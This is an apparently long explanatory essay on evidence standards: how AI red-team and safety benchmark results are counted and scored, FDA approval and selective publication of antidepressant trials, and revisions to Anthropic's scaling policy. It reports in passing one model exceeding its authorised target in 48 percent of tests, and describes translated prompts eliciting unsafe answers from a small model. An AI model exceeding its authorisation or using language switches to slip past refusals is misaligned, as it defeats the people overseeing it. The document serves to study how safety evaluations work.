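After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be confident only that the model fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day and one in 10,000 asks for dangerous help. That is 100,000 requests, so a model that passed all 1,000 trials might still give anywhere from zero to 300 dangerous answers a day. To lower the upper limit to one a day, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

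In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards and Astra in "0% of cases". The improvement is surely real, but OpenAI didn't give the number of trials. Zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 percent, while zero in 5,000 would limit it to 0.06 percent.

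Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to make it misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out which claims the results can support. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate will get through a test without failing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in the study has 2,100.

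| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Existing tests are good enough to detect common failures. If a model passes all 520 prompts, its failure rate is very unlikely to be as high as 1 in 100. But passing is almost no evidence against rare and catastrophic failures, since a model that fails once in 10,000 times would nearly always pass too. Kaur assumed these failure rates because published estimates are scarce, but the arithmetic is valid whatever the true rates are.

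The calculation also overstates how much most tests show, because it treats every prompt as independent. Many prompts are rewordings of one another, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse another. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 related prompts and a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 290 independent ones. The limit in the chatbot example would then rise from 300 dangerous answers a day to about 1,000.

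Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, the developer learns very little when it fails. To measure a team's skill, the developer has to test it on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that developers almost never report the result. For example, four outside companies found no serious jailbreak in Astra, but that is hard to weigh without knowing how often they would have found one in a model with weaker safeguards.

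A test result also depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful answer to 4 of 328 test prompts. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, and it didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number would have been more useful, because users receive individual answers. In nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found just one test for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

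### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

A developer would gain little by choosing among safety benchmarks if they all measured the same thing. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether five popular benchmarks do. All five took their lists of harms from AI companies' usage policies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another AI model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. They gave all five sets of prompts to 13 open models and had every scorer grade every answer, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

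The choice of scorer greatly affected the results. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated 97 percent of the answers to its prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated only about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models, a finding the researchers call suggestive.

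The safest and the least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever combination the researchers used. Models in the middle changed rank a lot, and one finance model spanned nine of the 13 places. A developer with an average model therefore has the most to gain from choosing a benchmark that favors it.

Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the harm. Their rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. It is fairly clear whether an answer helps a fraudster, but people can reasonably disagree about whether explaining how data breaches work endangers privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that laws such as the EU's AI Act require safety evaluations without specifying what counts as valid evidence, so developers can still choose the prompts, the scorer and the cut-off. They tested mostly small models, and the results may differ for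 stronger ones.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81 percent tested only for risks that researchers already knew well, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. On most of the others, a model that insults someone could get the same score as one that explains how to make a bomb.

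An earlier worry was that safety benchmarks did not measure safety at all. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared a range of models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better, which would make it easy to "safetywash", or pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. More capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge, for instance, because they knew more about making weapons.

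That study covered models that developers have long since replaced, so its correlations may not hold for current ones. A high correlation also doesn't prove deception, because a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes. Later research has focused on how the tests work. Besides the experiment with swapped scorers, Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2026 study by David Gringras, which found that results on one safety benchmark were generally almost useless for predicting results on another. This research shows how much freedom a company would have to choose a safety test that makes it look good, but not that any company has done so.

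### Why developers build so many tests

Developers can make a good case for being involved in testing. Hard benchmarks are expensive and require rare skills. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI approached several possible funders for the full version before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money. Without a sponsor, the benchmark might have been smaller, later or easier. Because OpenAI knew how it had trained its models, it also noticed how the ARC-AGI-3 software handicapped them.

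The argument that benchmark organisations need AI companies' money has become weaker. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath and more than $22 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's public list of donations. A well-funded organisation can also afford to run the tests. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

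Outsiders can sometimes find gaps with far fewer resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes an experiment that took about two hours on one laptop. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, translated prompts from a standard safety benchmark into five languages, including Hindi and Swahili, and gave them to a small open model from Meta. None of the 75 answers in English was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 in the other languages were. Software did the translating and grading, and nobody who speaks the languages checked the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and a company that tested only in English would have missed it. Gaikwad compares English-only testing with the FDA's policy from 1977 to 1993 of keeping women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, which left doctors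 with data mostly from men.

Developers' access to their models is still a strong argument for having them run safety tests. Only the developer can read a model's hidden reasoning, watch how real users behave or easily train a deliberately dangerous version to check how well its testers work. Outsiders will depend on developers for this kind of evidence as long as the models stay private. But a developer that has run a safety test already knows how many trials it ran, how many failed and how it scored them, and it could publish this information with almost no extra effort.

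## Antidepressants: how much benefit counts as effective

On average, antidepressants reduce depression scores by about two points more than placebo on a 52-point scale. Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether so small a benefit is worthwhile, but the FDA has no published minimum for the size of an antidepressant's benefit, so a company could sell its drug without settling the argument. The agency long asked for two trials in which the drug did better than placebo, and a company could run as many trials as it liked to get those two.

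### Two successes in any number of trials

US law has required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of a drug's effectiveness since 1962, and the FDA took the plural to mean at least two. Companies must submit all the trials they ran for an application, so the agency's reviewers see the failures, but for antidepressants they did not count failed trials against successful ones. A drug with two successful trials could meet the standard even if four others had failed.

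The FDA had a good reason for this. Trials of effective antidepressants often fail to show a benefit, and if an established drug in the same trial also fails to beat placebo, the trial probably could not have detected any drug's benefit. Counting such failures against new drugs would have kept useful ones off the market.

The rule could still be very generous. In 2014, Irving Kirsch, a psychologist and prominent critic of antidepressants, described how vilazodone was approved. Its first five trials failed, with an average advantage over placebo of less than half a point. Two more trials then succeeded, with an advantage of about 1.7 points, and the FDA approved the drug in 2011.

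If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least two successes in *n* independent trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The formula calculates the chance of at least two successes by subtracting the chances of none and exactly one from 1. An ineffective drug beats placebo by luck in about 2.5 percent of trials, while a typical effective antidepressant beats it in about half.

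| Trials run | Ineffective drug gets two successes | Drug that wins half its trials gets two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 89% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 99% |

An ineffective drug is about as likely to succeed in at least two of ten trials as in a single trial. Most companies ran fewer than ten. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004, or about six trials per drug. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 positive. If all 12 drugs had been useless, luck would have produced only about two positive trials. The standard admitted drugs with small effects, but luck cannot explain the approvals as a group.

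### The FDA's turn towards one trial

The number of trials matters more if one success is enough for approval. An ineffective drug tested in six trials has a 14 percent chance of at least one success, compared with a 0.9 percent chance of at least two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue for the FDA's new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products.

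They accepted that a second trial guards against a chance result, but argued that researchers now understand how most new drugs work and can check their effects on the body in other ways. They added that two trials can both mislead if they use a poor comparator or a badly chosen outcome, and said reviewers would examine a single trial more closely. A trial of this kind costs $30 million to $150 million by their estimate, so requiring only one would save sponsors a lot of money. They hoped this would also weaken the industry's main justification for high prices.

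Antidepressants fit this argument poorly. Prasad and Makary wrote that the agency might still require more trials when a drug's mechanism is "nebulous" or nonspecific, or when the outcome measured is short-term or fluctuates. Nobody fully understands how antidepressants relieve depression, and companies test them in short trials on symptoms that rise and fall on their own.

The FDA gave more detail in June in a nonbinding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). If scientists do not understand a disease and a drug's mechanism well, a single trial may have to meet a stricter statistical cut-off than usual. However, successful trials of similar approved drugs can count as confirmatory evidence. A company developing another SSRI might therefore need only one new trial, while a company developing a new kind of antidepressant might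 need two.

In the draft, the FDA also writes that it should consider all relevant trials, and that a sound trial which rules out a meaningful benefit could cast doubt on the successful ones. The agency requires a benefit to be "clinically meaningful" in its own judgment. If reviewers applied these standards strictly to antidepressants, they might reject drugs like vilazodone. But the draft gives no number for a meaningful benefit, so they would have a lot of discretion.

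For medicines in general, the change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines introduced in 2020 had just one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals had most often been based on one study since 2017.

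The new default is also uncertain. Prasad and Makary have both left their posts. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, distanced the agency from some of the policies Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Diamantas did so in an unreleased letter to a member of Congress, and BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) pointed out that this left companies and patients unsure where they stood. The June draft still favours wider use of single trials, and its comment period ended on September 22. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reported in December that the European regulator accepts single trials only if they are exceptionally compelling, and that its leaders oppose making one trial a "rigid, default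 position".

### The trials that doctors could read about

FDA reviewers saw the failed antidepressant trials, but doctors mostly did not. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues could measure the difference because companies have to report each trial's planned primary outcome to the agency. They collected the FDA's reviews of the 74 trials, which had 12,564 adult patients, and searched for a journal article on each one. When they found none, they wrote to the company to ask.

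Of 74 antidepressant trials, the FDA judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and three were published as not positive. Someone who read all 51 published articles would have concluded that 94 percent of the trials succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51 percent positive.

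The 11 articles resemble the 2001 paper on Study 329. In each case, the drug had failed on the trial's primary outcome, and the article presented a different, favourable result in its place. Nine of the articles left out the primary result altogether.

The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. The increase ranged from 11 percent for controlled-release paroxetine to 69 percent for nefazodone. Ordinary paroxetine, which had shown little benefit for teenagers in Study 329, had the largest effect of any of the drugs in adults, at 0.42 in the FDA's files and 0.59 in the journals.

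Leaving out unpublished trials accounts for somewhat more of the inflation than the way journal articles reported the published ones. By the FDA's figures, the average effect size was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Omitting the unpublished trials raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the articles' reporting of the rest raises it to 0.41.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also ignored articles that combined several trials, so some trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in such articles. Journals are less likely to explain the 11 articles that presented failures as successes, because the authors and the sponsor decide which result to put first. Companies had run all 74 trials, so the study can't show whether independent researchers would have behaved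 better.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74. The FDA did not consider 52 of these 105 trials positive, and 25 of the 52 were published in journals. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive. Another five had their primary outcome reported accurately, but their abstracts still concluded that the drug worked. A doctor who read only abstracts would therefore have seen at most ten of the 52 described as failures.

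Reporting has improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) updated the original study with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved since 2008. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47 percent), compared with three of 36 negative trials (8 percent) in the original study. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, down from 0.10. One reason may be that public trial registration became more common and then compulsory in these years.

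### The Hamilton scale and the three-point criterion

Max Hamilton, a British psychiatrist, published the Hamilton scale in 1960 to measure how ill depressed patients were, long before any company had an SSRI to test. The usual version has 17 items. A clinician scores some from 0 to 4 and others from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 52 points.

The items don't all measure depression equally well. Low mood can contribute at most four points, while three questions about sleep can contribute six. A drug that makes patients sleepy can therefore improve their scores without making them happier. An SSRI can worsen scores by upsetting the stomach or reducing sexual interest, because the scale counts both as symptoms.

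In 2004 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on treatments, defined how much better than placebo a drug had to be for the difference to count as clinically significant. The difference had to reach three points on the Hamilton scale or an effect size of 0.5, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The guideline committee chose these figures by judgment, without a study of how much improvement patients would notice. An effect size of 0.5 is conventionally called "medium", following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 "small" and offered both figures as rough guides.

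The two versions of the criterion, a three-point difference and an effect size of 0.5, are equivalent only if the standard deviation is 6 (3 ÷ 6 = 0.5). With a standard deviation of 8, as in Study 329, three points is an effect size of 0.375. The journals' average effect size of 0.41 would then meet the three-point threshold (0.41 × 8 ≈ 3.3) but not the 0.5 threshold. The FDA's average of 0.31 would meet neither.

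### How large the average benefit is

Kirsch had made the small benefit a public issue before NICE published its criterion. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes an early analysis for which he and his colleagues obtained the FDA's data on 38 trials of six popular antidepressants. Patients on placebo improved 82 percent as much as patients on the drugs, and the average difference was less than two points.

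Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008), in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, then applied the NICE criterion to 35 trials of four drugs. Patients improved by 9.6 points on a drug and 7.8 on placebo. The difference of 1.8 points, an effect size of 0.32, was well below the criterion. It reached three points only among patients with initial scores of about 28 or more, mainly because they improved less on placebo. Kirsch and his colleagues concluded that there was "little evidence to support the prescription of antidepressant medication" except to the most severely depressed.

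Turner had found almost exactly the same effect size a month before Kirsch but drew a milder conclusion. In *Efficacy of antidepressants* (2008), he and Robert Rosenthal, a co-author of the publication study, compared the two analyses and advised doctors to be careful about the drugs' benefits but not to dismiss them. In their own study, each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when they combined its trials. Nobody disputed the data much, so their disagreement with Kirsch was about how large a benefit a drug must show to count as effective.

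The finding on severity has held up less well than the finding on average benefit. Nearly all the trials Kirsch used had enrolled patients with similar, high scores, which makes it hard to detect how the benefit varies with severity. Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013), in *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants*, reanalysed the same data with several other methods and found that severity made no difference to the benefit.

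Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, combined 522 published and unpublished trials with 116,477 patients. All 21 drugs beat placebo, and headlines announced that the drugs worked, but the average effect size was 0.30, no larger than Kirsch had reported. The team rated 82 percent of the trials as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Turner was on the team, as was John Ioannidis, who had asked ten years earlier whether the effectiveness of antidepressants was a myth.

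In 2022 Marc Stone and colleagues at the FDA published the most detailed analysis so far, using individual scores from 73,388 patients in 232 trials that companies had submitted between 1979 and 2016. Patients improved by 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo, a difference of about 1.75 before rounding. The difference grew with severity, which supports Kirsch's view. These analyses share many trials, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the FDA's files include unpublished trials, so selective publication can't have greatly inflated the average.

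### How a cut-off enlarges a small difference

Researchers often report how many patients responded to a drug, which can make a benefit sound much larger than the average improvement does. Suppose patients improve by an average of 10 points on a drug and 8 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group. The effect size is 0.25. If "response" means an improvement of at least 12 points, and improvements follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of patients on the drug respond, compared with 31 percent on placebo.

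A two-point difference has become nine more responders in every 100 patients, or a response rate that is 30 percent higher. Other cut-offs give other impressions:

| Improvement needed to count as a response | Drug | Placebo | Increase in response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 77% | 69% | 12% |
| 12 points | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| 20 points | 11% | 7% | 58% |

The drug is the same in every row, so a company could truthfully advertise a 12 percent increase or a 58 percent one. If the drug gives every patient exactly two extra points, the nine extra responders in the middle row would have improved by 10 to 12 points anyway. The drug moved them past the cutoff for responders, but they would have felt nearly as well without it.

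Odds ratios can make the benefit look larger. The odds of responding are the number of patients who respond divided by the number who don't. In the example, they are 0.67 on the drug and 0.45 on placebo, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. The response rate is only 30 percent higher on the drug, but a reader could mistake the odds ratio for a 50 percent increase. Cipriani and colleagues reported their main results as odds ratios, which ranged from 1.37 for reboxetine to 2.13 for amitriptyline.

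Clinicians adopted response rates at least partly because doctors and patients find "four in ten got much better" easier to understand than an effect size. Cipriani's team used a standard definition of response, a fall of at least half in the patient's score, so it did not pick a cut-off to suit the results.

### A small benefit, or one that the average understates

The simplest reading of the evidence is that antidepressants do very little for most people. In 2013 Stefan Leucht and colleagues compared Hamilton scores with clinicians' overall impressions of the same patients. Scores had typically fallen by up to three points in patients whom clinicians rated as unchanged, and by about seven in those rated as minimally improved. By that standard, clinicians wouldn't notice a two-point difference between drug and placebo. Even two points may overstate the drugs' effect, because patients who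 get nausea or a dry mouth can guess that they are not on placebo, and their hopes may then improve their scores.

A small benefit also has to outweigh side effects and, for some people, a difficult withdrawal. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. Six-week trials don't much help someone decide whether to take a pill for years.

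Defenders of antidepressants reply that Leucht's seven-point threshold applies to one person's improvement, while the two-point benefit is an average over all patients. An average benefit of 1.75 points could mean that every patient gains 1.75, or that a quarter of them gain seven and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, patients would have good reason to try the drug and stop if it didn't help.

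Stone's analysis gives this reply some support. The scores fitted a mixture of three groups, whose average improvements were about 16, 9 and 2 points. The group with the largest improvement included 24.5 percent of patients on a drug and 9.6 percent of those on placebo, so about 15 percent of patients might owe a large improvement to the drug. Fewer patients on a drug were in the group that barely improved, 12.2 percent compared with 21.5 percent on placebo.

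But the three groups are a mathematical description, and no one can say which patients belong to which. In 2020 Klaus Munkholm and colleagues found that scores vary about as much on antidepressants as on placebo. If a drug helped some people a lot and others not at all, one might expect more variation on the drug, so this is a fair objection to the simplest version of the argument. It doesn't rule out Stone's version, in which the drug adds patients to the top group and removes them from the bottom one, so the overall spread hardly changes.

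Outsiders can't fully test the model. For *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, researchers asked Stone's team for its data. Because the companies own parts of the data, the researchers received only the number of patients with each combination of starting and final scores, without any record of which trial each patient had been in.

Defenders of antidepressants also blame the Hamilton depression scale for the small measured benefit. In 2016 Fredrik Hieronymus and colleagues reanalysed 32 comparisons of SSRIs with placebo from company trials. The drug failed to beat placebo on the total score in 18 of them, but on the question about depressed mood in only three. If the questions about sleep and digestion add noise, or count side effects as symptoms of depression, the total score understates how much the drugs improve mood.

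Keller and colleagues also relied on mood questions when Study 329 failed on its primary outcomes, so this argument deserves some suspicion. Hieronymus at least used the same question in every trial, and low mood is an obvious thing to measure in depression. Other researchers can repeat such work only if companies share patients' answers to each question. *Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression* used data on 15 of Eli Lilly's trials, obtained through a data-sharing website, but one trial listed in the FDA's files was unavailable.

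The average benefit is small and well established, but how much it varies among patients is still uncertain. The second reading seems at least partly right, since depression varies so much that it would be odd if a drug helped everyone equally. But neither a response rate nor Stone's model can show that a particular patient improved because of the drug. Researchers could learn more by switching the same people between drug and placebo several times. Such trials are hard to run and interpret, because depression often improves on its own and stopping a drug can itself cause symptoms.

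### What sponsors caused and what others chose

Drug companies bear most responsibility for the gap between the FDA's files and the journals. They owned the data, and the 1998 memo on Study 329 is strong evidence that one of them withheld a failed trial for commercial reasons. Turner's comparison shows a strong pattern among the other missing trials, but not who caused it. Companies also decided how many trials to run, and the FDA's rule made extra attempts worthwhile.

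Sponsorship may also have affected some of the results. Cipriani and colleagues found that an antidepressant tended to do better in trials where it was the new drug than in those where it was the older comparator. This resembles the pattern in antipsychotic trials, although enthusiasm for new drugs could also explain this result.

Regulators and clinicians made the other choices, mostly for their own reasons. Hamilton designed his scale for use in the clinic. The FDA had scientific reasons for accepting placebo as the comparator, and it accepted short trials partly because keeping depressed people on placebo for months is hard to defend. NICE's criterion worked against the companies. None of these studies shows that companies persuaded the FDA to leave the minimum benefit undefined, though the companies gained from that omission.

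Selective publication made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were, but even the journals' inflated effect size of 0.41 is below NICE's threshold of 0.5. If companies had published every trial, psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether an average benefit of two points was enough.

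## Anthropic's scaling policy: when a model counts as dangerous

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In contrast, drug regulators rule on each antidepressant, though they publish no minimum for its benefit. Anthropic set out its thresholds in September 2023 in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI developer, and had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. In the biggest revision, it dropped an implied promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition between developers as its main reason.

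### Safety levels and the implied pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), whenever a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what such capable models would require.

Anthropic once described its scaling policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund take this to mean that the company would pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

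Anthropic (2026) later judged that the policy had partly worked. To meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, the company built better filters for dangerous questions about weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and the thresholds proved too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle how high the risk was, partly because stronger models come out before such trials finish.

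Anthropic had loosened several requirements before 2026. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It also dropped a rule that tests should give warning well before a model reached a threshold, because its methods couldn't reliably predict how far a model was from the threshold.

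In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, so that it no longer included any sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, which invites suspicion. The timing is the only evidence for a commercial motive, so the evidence is of the fourth grade.

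### Clauses about careless rivals

The pause was always conditional. In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version broadened the clause so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate if it did so. OpenAI's marginal risk clause uses similar reasoning.

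Williams and Freund call this an escape clause. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and the two researchers criticise Anthropic for not correcting them. Williams and Freund themselves had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises, on its own, to keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, and that developers whose models cross a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

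The company also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them.

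Three commitments depend on competitors:

1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
2. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay if necessary.
3. If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

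None of these requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, when competitive pressure would be strongest and a binding promise would matter most.

Anthropic cites this situation as its reason for the change. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It also cites slow government action and the cost of the highest levels of security, one of which a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

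This is evidence of the third grade, and the clearest among the AI cases, because the company itself says competition drove the change. Anthropic's account is also partly self-serving, since it depends on the world being safer with the company at the frontier. An outsider who doubts that has much less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first. They still think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies a release will get less attention. They worry that some of the 11 companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without becoming more transparent. Anthropic will also be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own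 progress and decides what to redact.

But they became more positive as they studied the new version. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and no other frontier developer published a structured explanation of why it was going ahead with its models. They also considered an honest statement of limits better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They suggested promises that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have made these promises even if its competitors did not, so competition only partly explains why it committed to so little.

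### Five wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research, which OpenAI also tracks as "AI self-improvement". Anthropic added a threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

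On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower level. The only evidence of a commercial motive is again the timing, which could suggest that Anthropic removed a threshold its model was about to cross. Removing it saved Anthropic little work, because the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

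| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can do all of an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate levels with different safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, but "progress" means the capabilities of AI as a whole, not researchers' productivity |
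| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to speed up further |

The doubling is a bigger jump than it sounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates it with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

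one year at the old pace: 3 × 3 = 9

two years at the old pace: 9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold improvement in one year (9 × 9), because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3). That equals three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control, must be three times as fast.

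Researchers' own work would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that their labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally. In that case, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the speed at which researchers work. Combined with Anthropic's example, this gives a rough formula, in which *L* is how many times faster the researchers work:

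overall pace = (1 + √*L*) ÷ 2

If AI makes researchers twice as fast, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. Researchers must work nine times as fast for overall progress to double. The formula and the number are approximate. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easy discoveries run out.

The different wordings would therefore have applied to very different models. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would have reached the lower level in version 2.1, even if Anthropic's overall progress had hardly changed. Readers of version 3.0 could take "two years of progress" to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, or that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast. The first would happen long before the second. In April Anthropic said it had always meant the second, and called the change minor.

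In July, Anthropic decided that AI tools don't cross the threshold if they only restore progress to its old pace after other problems would have cut it in half, even though the tools have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them. It argues that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic also now measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much, which is a demanding baseline.

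But the July wording is also easy to meet in some ways, because a doubling counts even if Anthropic only expects it, and automation need only be a plausible cause. The revisions don't all favour the company, and Anthropic's explanation that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" is believable. Even so, Anthropic rewrote the threshold twice while using it, and a drug company that did the same with the primary outcome of a running trial would have trouble convincing the FDA.

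### Why a company might declare late

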